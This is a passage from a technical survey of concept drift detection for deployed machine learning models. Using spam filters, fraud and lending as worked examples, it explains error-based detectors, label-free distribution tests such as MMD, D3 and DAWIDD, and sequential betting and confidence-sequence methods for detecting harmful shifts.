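EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, measures the number of examples between consecutive mistakes. It tracks the mean $p'$ and standard deviation $s'$ of these distances and stores the highest value of $p' + 2s'$. It warns when the current value falls below 95% of that maximum and raises an alarm when it falls below 90%. At a 10% error rate, mistakes are 10 emails apart on average. If the error rate rises to 12%, the average distance falls to 8.3, which would eventually trigger an alarm unless the old distances diluted the new ones too much. According to Khan and Sadaoui, EDDM is better than DDM for moderately gradual changes and worse for sudden ones.

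They also note that noise easily misleads it. One reason is that the 90% limit stays the same however little data there is. At a 10% error rate, the distances between mistakes have a standard deviation of about 9.5, so after 30 mistakes the estimated mean is still uncertain by about 17%, and a fall of 10% may be due to chance.

STEPD compares the model's accuracy on the latest 30 examples with its accuracy on all earlier ones, using a standard test for equal proportions. It warns at a p-value below 0.05 and raises an alarm below 0.003. For a filter with a 10% error rate, 9 mistakes in the latest 30 emails trigger an alarm, whether there were 1,000 earlier emails or 10,000. STEPD quickly detects the jump to 30%, but would often miss a rise to 15%, which produces an average of 4.5 mistakes in 30 emails.

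The test relies on an approximation that is poor when counts are small. At a 10% error rate, a window of 30 predictions contains 3 mistakes on average. A later variant, FPDD, switches to Fisher's exact test when either window has fewer than five mistakes or fewer than five correct predictions. Fisher's test is valid for samples of any size.

Other detectors set their limits using Hoeffding's inequality, as ADWIN does. DDM's limits assume that the error rate is roughly normally distributed, but Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent values with any distribution within a fixed range. FHDDM compares the error rate in a sliding window of the last $n$ predictions with the lowest rate in any earlier window. The inequality limits the chance that a window's average differs from its true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more to at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If the user sets this chance to one in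 a million, a window of 200 needs a rise of about 19 percentage points to trigger an alarm. If the filter's error rate jumped from 10% to 30%, the window would reach that threshold after about 190 emails, however long the filter had been stable. A window of 100 needs a rise of 27 points, more than this jump provides on average. In practice, the lowest earlier rate will be below the true rate by chance, so alarms come sooner, including false ones.

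HDDM uses similar bounds without a fixed window. One version compares plain averages and is meant for abrupt drift, while the other gives recent results more weight and is meant for gradual drift. That division is not reliable. When Sakurai (2025) compared both versions with DDM and EDDM in *Performance of Algorithms and an Ensemble Strategy for Detecting Heterogeneous Drifts*, the weighted version had the best overall balance, doing especially well on abrupt drift and less well on incremental drift.

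EWMA charts, named for their exponentially weighted moving average, also favour recent results. With a weight $r$ for the newest loss, the average is $z_t = (1-r)z_{t-1} + r x_t$. If the normal error rate is $p_0$, the standard deviation of this average settles at

$$\sigma_z = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)\frac{r}{2-r}},$$

and the chart raises an alarm when $z_t > p_0 + L\sigma_z$. A larger $r$ makes the chart respond faster to sudden changes but also to noise.

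The choice of $L$ strongly affects how often false alarms occur. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and the commonly suggested $r = 0.2$, $\sigma_z$ is 0.1, so $L = 3$ puts the limit at 0.4. Starting from its normal level of 0.1, the average rises to 0.28 after one mistake and 0.42 after a second in a row. The chance of mistakes on both emails in any consecutive pair is 1%, so false alarms would be frequent. Users therefore choose $L$ to give an acceptable average time between false alarms. Khan and Sadaoui describe EWMA charts as suitable for both abrupt and gradual drift.

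### When one class is rare

A model's overall error rate can rise only slightly when the model starts failing on a rare class. Suppose 1% of a bank's card payments are fraudulent, and its model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Its overall error rate is 1.19%. Then the fraudsters change their methods, and the model catches only 20% of the frauds. It now misses four times as many as before, but its overall error rate rises only to 1.79%. If the change came after 10,000 stable payments, DDM would need about 6,300 more payments to raise an alarm, and by then the model would have missed about 50 frauds.

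The simplest remedy is to monitor the rare class separately. If DDM tracked only the share of frauds missed, which rises from 20% to 80%, it would raise an alarm after about 15 frauds, or 1,500 payments. Bayram and colleagues list several detectors designed for streams with a rare class. DDM-OCI applies DDM's idea to the share of the rare class that the model catches. Linear Four Rates monitors the share of each class that the model gets right and the share of each kind of prediction that is correct. Others monitor the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model gives a random fraud a higher score than a random honest payment.

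Separate error rates for each class also keep analysts from mistaking a change in the mix of classes for a decline in the model's performance. If frauds rise from 1% to 3% of payments and the model handles each class as well as before, its overall error still rises, from 1.19% to 1.57%.

Another approach is to rebalance the data. Toor, Usman and colleagues (2020), in *Mining Massive E-Health Data Streams for IoMT Enabled Healthcare Systems*, extended RDDM, which makes no allowance for rare classes. Their version adds artificial rare-class examples to the window using SMOTE, which interpolates between real ones. It did better than RDDM, EDDM and STEPD in almost all their experiments, though all 48 datasets were synthetic. Rebalancing can stop the common class from dominating, but it adds no new evidence about the rare one, so if only five frauds have occurred since the change, a detector still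 has evidence from only five.

### Loss and drift can come apart

So far, this section has treated a rise in error as a sign of drift and a reason to retrain. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, worked out when that is justified. Suppose a model $h$ was the best available before a change. Let $L_1^*$ be its loss then, $L_2(h)$ its loss afterwards, and $L_2^*$ the loss of the best model for the new data. By simple algebra,

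$$\underbrace{L_2(h) - L_2^*}_{\text{gain from retraining}} = \underbrace{L_2(h) - L_1^*}_{\text{observed rise in loss}} + \; (L_1^* - L_2^*).$$

If the best achievable loss stays the same, the last term is zero and the observed rise equals the gain from retraining. Hinder and colleagues proved more generally that, under this condition and with a learning algorithm that finds the best model given enough data, retraining helps if and only if the old model's loss has risen. If the task gets harder or easier, the loss can rise when retraining wouldn't help, or fail to rise when it would.

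Suppose a user who mislabels 5% of emails at random grows careless and starts mislabelling 15%. A perfect filter's measured error rises from 5% to 15%, and a detector raises an alarm. This counts as real drift, but retraining doesn't help because the best filter is still the same.

In the opposite case, a user who used to mislabel 10% of emails becomes careful and mislabels only 2%. At the same time, a new kind of spam starts getting past the filter and adds 8 percentage points to the filter's error rate. The error rate stays at 10%, so the detector raises no alarm, although a retrained filter could bring the rate down to 2%. The detectors described here would also raise no alarm if the error rate fell, because they test only for increases.

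A change in the inputs alone can leave the loss unchanged or raise it sharply, depending on the model. If half a user's mail is suddenly in Portuguese and the filter handles Portuguese just as well, its error rate will not change. Hinder and colleagues give an example where the error rises. Points lie in a square centred on zero, and a point's label is positive when its two coordinates have the same sign. The stream first shows only the left half of the square, where points below the horizontal axis are positive, and then only the right half, where points above it are positive. The rule never changes, so there is no real drift. But a linear model with its boundary along the horizontal axis would label every point in the left half correctly and every point in the right half incorrectly. A decision tree can represent the rule for both halves, but it still needs training data from the right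 half to label points there correctly.

They confirmed in experiments that virtual drift can make models less accurate. They took eleven standard datasets, shuffled them to remove any existing drift, and then added real or virtual drift in a controlled way. Each kind significantly reduced accuracy for nearly every combination of dataset and model. After virtual drift, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers benefited most from keeping the older data, while naive Bayes and two linear models did not benefit. DDM responds to an alarm by training a new model only on data since the warning, so with the more flexible models it can discard examples that are still useful.

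In their survey of drift monitoring, Hinder and colleagues call loss a reasonable signal when the goal is to keep a model accurate, but generally unsuitable for finding out whether the data have changed. A spam filter's user, for example, cares about misfiled mail, so a change in the data that causes no extra mistakes may need no response. Error-based detectors ignore such changes, which Bayram and colleagues say makes them less prone to false alarms than detectors that react to any change in the data.

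Monitoring errors protects against a model getting worse, which is what most users fear, but it does not reveal when a model could be much better. The error rate alone is also not enough to tell whether a rise came from an outdated model or a harder task. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that, up to a point, models tend to be more accurate when their detectors simply raise more alarms, so good accuracy does not prove that the alarms were right.

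Late labels add to the detector's own delay. If a lender's labels take a year to arrive, a change that begins with January's borrowers cannot show up fully in the error rate until the following January.

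## Detecting drift without labels

A lender that waits a year to learn who has repaid still receives new loan applications every day. It can compare recent applications, or a model's outputs on them, with older ones to detect changes before the repayment labels arrive. This gives early warning of some drifts, but others are impossible to detect without labels, however much unlabeled data arrives.

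### When only the labels change

Suppose half of a user's mail is shop newsletters and half is notices from an employer. The user reports the newsletters as spam and keeps the notices, and the filter learns to classify them that way. Then the user retires, starts to enjoy the newsletters and reports the notices, which keep coming. The mixture of mail is the same, so $P(X)$ has not changed, but every label has flipped and the filter's error rate goes from 0% to 100%.

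No detector that uses only the emails can find this drift, because the emails have the same distribution whether or not the labels have flipped. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm before the flip still has a 1% chance of raising an alarm after it. Using more emails would not help, and neither would using the filter's predictions or confidence, because a fixed filter computes both from the emails.

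Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, analysed which changes are detectable before the labels arrive. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) summarizes the result in a table, in which "important" means that the change affects the decision rule:

| | $P(Y \mid X)$ changes | $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| $P(X)$ changes | Important and observable | Observable |
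| $P(X)$ stays the same | Important but unobservable | No drift |

Even when the inputs change, a test on them cannot show whether the labels have changed too. Krempl and Spiliopoulou, in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, state that detecting real drift from unlabelled data requires a change in $P(X)$ that is related to the change in $P(Y \mid X)$. The spam campaign that adopted the phrase "Facebook support" meets this condition because it made the phrase a sign of spam and also raised its frequency from 2.5 to 10 per 1,000 emails, which can be counted without labels. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, point out that many methods advertised as concept drift detectors monitor only $P(X)$ and assume that $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ change together, which is not guaranteed.

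The alternative is to wait for the labels. In *What Changed?* (2026), a detector that found real drift after 1,300 examples needed 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 late. The delay did not affect its detection of virtual drift, which needs no labels. The model keeps making mistakes during the wait. In *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive model on an artificial stream with four abrupt drifts, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 66% when they delayed the labels.

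An early signal can therefore be useful even if it is unreliable. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats a change in the inputs as an early indicator of real drift. Its method combines the votes of six detectors, whose signals include the model's uncertainty and its delayed error rate.

### Comparing one feature at a time

Hinder and colleagues describe drift detectors by a common scheme with four stages:

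1. Collect the data, usually as a reference window of older examples and a window of recent ones.
2. Describe each window, for example by a histogram or a trained model.
3. Compute a score for how much the descriptions differ.
4. Calibrate the score, for example by converting it to a p-value, so that a threshold has a known meaning.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the length of an email. For every length $x$, it finds the share of emails in each window that are no longer than $x$. Its score is the largest difference between these shares:

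$$D = \max_x \left| F_{old}(x) - F_{new}(x) \right|.$$

If 40% of the older emails and 60% of the recent ones have at most 100 words, $D$ is at least 0.2. When nothing has changed, the distribution of $D$ does not depend on how email lengths are distributed, so a standard formula gives the threshold. For two windows of 250 emails and a false-alarm probability of 0.001, the threshold is about 0.17.

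KSWIN applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a sliding window, comparing the newest values with an equally large random sample of the older ones. With the common settings of 30 values per sample and a significance level of 0.005, it raises an alarm only if the share of values at or below some point differs between the samples by nearly 50 percentage points or more. KSWIN can monitor any stream of numbers, including a model's errors or uncertainty.

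For data with many features, a detector can test each feature and use the smallest p-value, but each test increases the chance of a false alarm. With 100 independent features and a significance level of 0.001 per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 10% per check. Dividing the significance level by 100 reduces this chance to 0.1%, but raises the threshold for $D$ from 0.17 to 0.22.

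Testing features separately also misses changes in how often they occur together. For example, half of all emails might mention an invoice and half might contain a link. At first, these are the same emails. Later, every email has exactly one of the two features. Each feature still occurs in half of the emails, so tests on single features detect no change.

### Comparing whole examples

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole examples. It uses a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. If $x$ and $x'$ are random examples from the old distribution and $z$ and $z'$ from the new one, the squared MMD is

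$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(x,z)].$$

The squared MMD is the average similarity within the old data, plus the average within the new data, minus twice the average between them. In the example with invoices and links, say the kernel gives 1 for two emails that match in both features, 0.6 for two that differ in one, and 0.36 for two that differ in both. Two emails from the same period are equally likely to match in both features or differ in both, so their average similarity is 0.68. Emails from different periods always differ in exactly one feature, so their average is 0.6. The squared MMD is therefore $0.68 + 0.68 - 2 \times 0.6 = 0.16$, whereas without drift it would be zero.

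Estimates from samples are rarely exactly zero, so the detector usually calibrates them with a permutation test. The test shuffles the tags "old" and "new" among the examples many times and recomputes the score each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test can detect any difference between them. How much data it needs depends on how quickly the kernel's similarity falls with distance, which the user has to choose.

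D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, trains a classifier to tell old data from new. It labels the older examples in its window as 0 and the newer ones as 1, trains a logistic regression model on part of them, and tests it on the rest. D3 measures the classifier's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the classifier gives a random new example a higher score than a random old one. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell old examples from new ones, and D3 raises an alarm when the AUC exceeds a set threshold.

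D3 can detect only differences that its classifier can learn. Logistic regression scores each input with a weighted sum of its features, and in the example with invoices and links, every such score has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A decision tree with two levels could separate the periods perfectly, but the usual way of building trees picks one feature at a time, and neither feature helps on its own.

Alencar and colleagues describe the Image-Based Drift Detector (IBDD), which also avoids testing each feature separately. It converts a reference window and a recent window of the same size into greyscale images, then looks for drift in the differences between their pixels.

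### Testing whether the data depend on time

A badly placed cut between two windows makes a change look smaller than it is. Suppose a change comes after the first 50 of 250 emails, but the detector cuts the block in the middle. The "old" half then contains 50 emails from before the change and 75 from after it. If the change raised the share of emails with a link by 50 percentage points, the two halves differ by only 20 points.

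DAWIDD, short for Dynamic Adaptive Window Independence Drift Detection, needs no cut. It uses the definition of drift as dependence between data and time:

1. Take one window of $n$ examples and attach to each its timestamp or, if there is none, its position in the stream.
2. Compute a matrix $K_X$ of similarities between the examples and a matrix $K_T$ of similarities between their times.
3. Compute the score $\text{trace}(K_X H K_T H)$, where $H$ is a matrix that subtracts averages. The score is high if examples that are close in time also tend to be similar.
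4. Shuffle the times many times and recompute the score, which gives a p-value as for MMD.

When DAWIDD uses positions instead of timestamps, $K_T$ is the same for every window of a given size, so the detector can compute it and its shuffled versions once and reuse them. DAWIDD makes few assumptions about the form of the drift, which may be gradual or consist of several changes, but it therefore needs more data.

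For both DAWIDD and MMD, shuffling is valid only if the examples would be interchangeable without drift, so bursts of near-identical spam can cause false alarms here too.

### Controlled experiments

Hinder and colleagues compared these approaches on three kinds of artificial data, each with an abrupt drift and two features, to which they added three irrelevant ones by default. In the first, points fill a square that shifts along its diagonal. In the second, the two features are correlated and the correlation changes sign. In the third, two overlapping squares rotate by 90 degrees.

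Each stream had 750 examples, with the change at a random point between the 100th and 650th. The detectors worked on chunks of 150 or 250 examples, and the researchers ran every setting 500 times. They rated each detector by its AUC, here the probability that it scores a chunk with drift higher than one without. AUC measures how informative the scores are without fixing a threshold.

All the detectors did better when the drift was larger. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did little better than chance on the correlated features and the rotating squares, where the drift does not show in single features. D3 had similar trouble when it used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but the kernel methods did not. DAWIDD performed well. ShapeDD, which looks for the characteristic rise and fall of MMD as two adjacent windows pass over an abrupt change, was the best of the detectors that processed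 the stream as it arrived. Only a clustering method that had the whole stream at once did better.

Every detector performed worse when a stream contained several changes. For such streams, Hinder and colleagues recommend methods that analyse a block without splitting it, as DAWIDD does. They also found that the best classifier for D3 depended on the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier was the best of four on the correlated features and the worst on the shifting square.

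The researchers also tested models that learn what normal data look like from the first 100 examples and then score how unusual later ones are. These models did so poorly that the researchers raised the default drift size from 0.125 to 0.5 for that comparison. The experiments support choosing a detector to suit the expected drift, but the data were simple and every drift was abrupt, which favours ShapeDD.

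### Many features and learned embeddings

The detectors also got worse as the researchers added irrelevant features. To see why this affects MMD, suppose every feature is independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and drift shifts one of them by 1. With 5 features, the average squared distance between an old and a new example rises from 10 to 11. With 500 features, it rises from 1,000 to 1,001. The standard deviation of the squared distance is about 6 with 5 features and about 63 with 500, so the same shift is much harder to detect.

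D3's classifier could in principle learn to ignore the irrelevant features, but with few examples it also picks up chance patterns that do not hold for new data. Hinder and colleagues saw no benefit from the random forest's ability to select features. Tests on single features do not lose the signal in this way, but they produce more false alarms or need stricter thresholds.

A common remedy is to run the test on an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent an input. Two emails that make the same request can use very different words, but a good embedding places them close together. Hinder and colleagues argue that the description of the data matters more than the measure used to compare descriptions. In earlier work, they trained models to predict when an example arrived and built kernels from those models, which greatly improved detection.

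A test on an embedding can detect only changes that the embedding preserves. If a network trained to recognize topics gives English and Portuguese invoices almost the same numbers, the test may miss a switch to Portuguese, even if the spam filter works only in English. An embedding that separates languages strongly will cause an alarm at the same switch, even if the filter handles both languages equally well. The detector must also use the same version of the network for both windows, because a retrained network can give different numbers for the same email.

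### Using the model's outputs

Other detectors monitor the model's outputs. This reduces many features to a few numbers and ignores changes that do not affect the predictions. CDBD (Confidence Distribution Batch Detection) compares the model's confidence on a recent batch with its confidence on the training data. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) introduced MD3, which tracks how many examples fall near the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure. On ten datasets, MD3 raised significantly fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor features, and performed about as well as a detector that had all the labels. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) describes UDD, which passes a neural network's estimated uncertainty to ADWIN.

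Alencar and colleagues call MD3 a viable way to track changes in $P(Y \mid X)$. But it can work only if those changes also alter how many inputs lie near the boundary, and that number stays the same when the retired user's labels flip.

Confidence can also be a poor indicator of drift when the inputs do change. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (2024) notes that neural networks may assign high probability to wrong predictions on unfamiliar data. Its method instead trains several networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

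Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, monitor how well one model can imitate another:

1. Train the main model, called the teacher, on an initial batch of labelled data.
2. Replace the labels in that batch with the teacher's predictions, and train a second model, the student, to reproduce them.
3. For each new example, record a 1 if the student and teacher disagree and a 0 if they agree.
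4. Pass these values to an error-based detector such as the Page-Hinkley test.

The student learned to copy the teacher on the training data, so it may copy the teacher less accurately when the inputs change. Cerqueira and colleagues hypothesized that a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ could also affect how often the two models agree, but they acknowledged that without labels they can use only $P(X)$. Two fixed models will agree equally often on the same inputs, whatever the correct labels are.

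"STUDD: A Student–Teacher Method for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection" reports tests of the method on 19 streams, with the model retrained after each alarm. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. On recordings of flying insects with an abrupt change, STUDD scored 0.79, the same as a detector with immediate access to every label, while a model that was never updated scored 0.56. On bicycle rentals, STUDD scored 0.02, no better than the model without updates, while the detector with labels scored 0.31. STUDD can miss drift because its student and teacher models can keep agreeing while both are wrong.

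By average rank, STUDD needed the fewest labels for retraining of all the detectors tested, but it had the lowest predictive performance. It raised few alarms, and on at least six of the streams it used no more labels than the model without updates, which implies that it never triggered retraining on those streams.

PUDD, from Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, also uses the model's probabilities but requires true labels. For each example, it computes

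$$u = 1 - f_y(x),$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If a filter correctly labels one email with 95% confidence and another with 55%, both have an error of 0, but their values of $u$ are 0.05 and 0.45. PUDD puts all misclassified examples in one group, sorts the correctly classified ones into groups by $u$, and uses a chi-square test to check whether the sizes of the groups have changed.

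| | Wrong | Correct but unsure | Correct and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older 1,000 emails | 100 | 200 | 700 |
| Recent 1,000 emails | 100 | 400 | 500 |

In this invented example, the error rate is 10% in both windows, so a detector that monitors errors finds no change. But the chi-square statistic is 100, above the 13.8 needed for significance at 0.001. PUDD tests every possible cut between chunks of data without adjusting its threshold for the number of tests, so its overall false-alarm rate is higher than the one the user sets. It can detect drift before errors become more common, but it needs labels, so the lender would still have to wait for them.

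### Adding a few labels

When recent labels are difficult but not impossible to get, even a few can reveal a drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If a filter normally misclassifies 5% of emails, the chance that it misclassifies all five in a random sample is about 3 in 10 million. Five new labels would therefore be enough to detect the drift after the retired user's labels flip. Smaller changes require more labels. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, requires about 150.

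Pham and colleagues' method, CDSeer, groups recent examples into clusters and asks experts to label a small sample from across the clusters, at most about 1% of the window. It spreads those labels to similar examples and trains a second model on the labelled data. An error-based detector then monitors how often this model disagrees with the deployed one. Unlike STUDD's student, the second model learns from fresh labels, so it can reveal real drift even when $P(X)$ stays the same, provided that similar examples usually share a label. On a private dataset at the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer's precision was 57.1% better than that of an earlier method that also used some labels, and it needed 99% fewer labels.

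## Tests that stay valid when they run continuously

A detector that checks a spam filter every day runs its test hundreds of times a year. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent windows is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. That chance passes 50% at the 14th window. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) calls it a fundamental trap that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if someone keeps repeating it.

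False alarms are common in practice. *Who Drifted* (2026) calls the rolling z-test, which compares recent averages with older ones, the industry default. On streams without drift, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on one census dataset with no drift. The population stability index, a score popular in credit risk, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 examples a day, but on only 1.6 days on average with 200. The index compares the shares of examples in ten bins. With 50 examples, chance alone gives each feature a score of about 0.18, close to the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

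One remedy is to make each successive test stricter, so that the false-alarm probabilities add up to at most 5% however many tests follow. For example, the $i$-th test can use a level of $0.05 \times 6/(\pi^2 i^2)$. This is valid, but the 100th test then has a level of 3 in a million. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show that such corrections lose a lot of power because they ignore the overlap between successive tests that reuse earlier data.

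### Two kinds of guarantee

Some detectors guarantee a long average time between false alarms, called the average run length. Others limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5% over an endless stream. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that no detector can have both a finite average run length and a limit below 100%. A 5% limit leaves at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm, which makes the average run length infinite.

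A detector with a long average run length can also raise false alarms early. One that raises a false alarm immediately half the time, and after 20,000 emails otherwise, has an average run length of about 10,000 emails. Average run length suits a team that has time to investigate an occasional false alarm. If each alarm takes a system out of service, it makes more sense to limit the probability of ever raising a false one.

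### Betting against "no drift"

Tests with a lifetime limit are usually set up as a bet. Suppose a filter normally has an independent 10% chance of misclassifying each email. A bettor who suspects that the error rate has risen starts with a wealth of 1. Before each email, the bettor stakes 20% of their current wealth on the filter making a mistake. A winning bet returns ten times the stake.

A mistake multiplies the bettor's wealth by $0.8 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.8$, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the game is fair. On average, the bettor loses if the error rate is lower and gains if it is higher. After ten emails with one mistake, the bettor has 0.38 times the starting wealth. After ten with four mistakes, the bettor has 16 times the starting wealth, and another mistake brings this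 to 45 times.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits how often such luck can occur in a fair game:

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \leq \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the bettor stops when their wealth reaches 20. Their average wealth cannot exceed the initial 1, but it is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, so that probability is at most 1/20. A detector that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if someone checks it after every email.

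If the error rate is 30% from the start, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 emails. But after 1,000 emails at the normal error rate, wealth typically falls below $10^{-40}$, and the bettor has to win back the loss before an alarm is possible. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay of standard tests of this kind can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

They solve this by starting a new bet at every step and giving each one a share of the initial wealth. If the shares add up to at most 1, the lifetime limit still holds. For example, the $k$-th bet could start with $1/(k(k+1))$. If every bet starts with 1 instead, the detector guarantees only an average run length, as CUSUM does. The table compares these options when the filter's error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 emails and mistakes arrive at exactly their expected rate.

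| Betting scheme | Guarantee | Emails until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | At most 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 660 |
| New bets with shrinking shares | At most 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 110 |
| New bets that all start with 1 | Average run length of at least 10,000 | 60 |

In one of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's simulations, restarting made detection about 350 times faster for the latest change they tried.

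### Testing whether the order matters

The filter example assumes a known normal error rate. Conformal test martingales avoid that assumption by testing whether the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent examples from an unchanging distribution are exchangeable, so evidence against exchangeability is evidence of drift. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

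Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, build the test as follows:

1. Give each example a score, such as the true value minus the model's prediction.
2. Rank the newest score among all scores so far and convert the rank to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.
3. Multiply wealth by $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$, where $\epsilon$ is $-1$ for a bet on low ranks, $1$ for a bet on high ranks and $0$ for no bet.
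4. Raise an alarm when wealth reaches a threshold such as 100.

If the order carries no information, each $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, so the game is fair. If the newest of 100 scores is the third lowest, $p$ is about 0.03 and a bet on low ranks multiplies wealth by about 1.47. The method splits its wealth among the three bets and moves a little of it between them at each step. A threshold of 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) notes that this guarantee holds only if the decision to stop depends on the ranks alone. Using the raw data as well to decide when to stop can invalidate it.

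Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the stream to red ones. The delay before an alarm depended heavily on the choice of score. With a neural network and the signed error, the median delay was 55 wines. With support vector regression and the absolute error, it was 720, and at least a quarter of runs raised no alarm. A score that ignored quality and measured only each wine's distance from the nearest training example took only 29. In some runs wealth eventually stopped growing, because so many red wines had entered the comparison that they no longer looked unusual.

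### Tracking harm instead of change

Data can change without making a model's predictions worse. For example, a model might predict both red and white wines well even though they differ. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether a change is harmful, meaning that it raises the model's average loss, or risk, by more than a chosen tolerance.

Their method uses a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true mean at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true mean. One way to build it is to bet separately against each possible mean and discard a value when the wealth of the bettor against it reaches 20 times the starting amount. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones. With 1,000 results between 0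 and 1, an ordinary one-sided 95% bound based on Hoeffding's inequality lies 3.9 percentage points from the average. A bound valid at every sample size, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe, lies about 5.6 points away.

The method has three steps:

1. Before deployment, use labelled data to compute an upper bound $U$ on the model's normal risk.
2. After deployment, update a lower bound $L_t$ on its current risk as labels arrive, using a confidence sequence.
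3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

If the two bounds each fail with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The loss must be bounded and the examples independent, but the distribution may change in any way. In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas applied several distortions to images of handwritten digits. Only shifting the digits, which looks harmless to a person, consistently raised the network's error rate enough for an alarm. Fog added to photographs was consistently harmful only at the thickest of three levels.

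When the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average risk since deployment, so a failure that starts later takes longer to detect. If a filter with a 10% error rate and a tolerance of 5 points jumps to 30% after 1,000 emails, its average error passes 15% only after another 333. If the jump comes after 10,000 emails, it takes another 3,333. Starting a new test at every step avoids this added delay but guarantees only an average run length, the expected time until a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops this kind of detector and finds that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

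Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested conformal martingales on slow drifts, which behaved much the same whether the drift was harmful or harmless. The martingales did not grow when a harmful shift was present from the first example, because the order of the data then carried no information.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

Risk tracking needs labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. These predictions are often poor, so the method uses them only to flag likely large errors, and tracks how often it does so. Across many artificial shifts, it caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. On census data with natural differences between US states and years, the method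 caught 48% of harmful shifts, compared with 1% for averaging.

The method's guarantee assumes that examples with small errors are not wrongly flagged more often after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only slight violations in realistic tests. But like any label-free detector, the method cannot detect a change in the labels alone.

A few true labels remove the need for that assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label most of the data and a small sample of true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the model's labels imply that a filter misclassifies 8% of unlabelled emails. On the sample with true labels, they imply an error rate of 9%, but the true rate is 15%. The corrected estimate is $8 + (15 - 9) = 14\%$. This estimate is unbiased however poor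 the model's labels are, though poor labels make it noisier.

One test used increasingly noisy images, with one true label for every 15 unlabelled images. The risk crossed the limit at step 600, and the method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 when using true labels alone. A label-free method raised no alarm. The gain was similar for a language model that answers questions. These tests allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would mean longer delays.

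### Allowing for expected changes in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal martingales to tolerate mild virtual drift. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the model already handles well, no alarm is needed. WATCH therefore gives more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones when it ranks a new patient's score.

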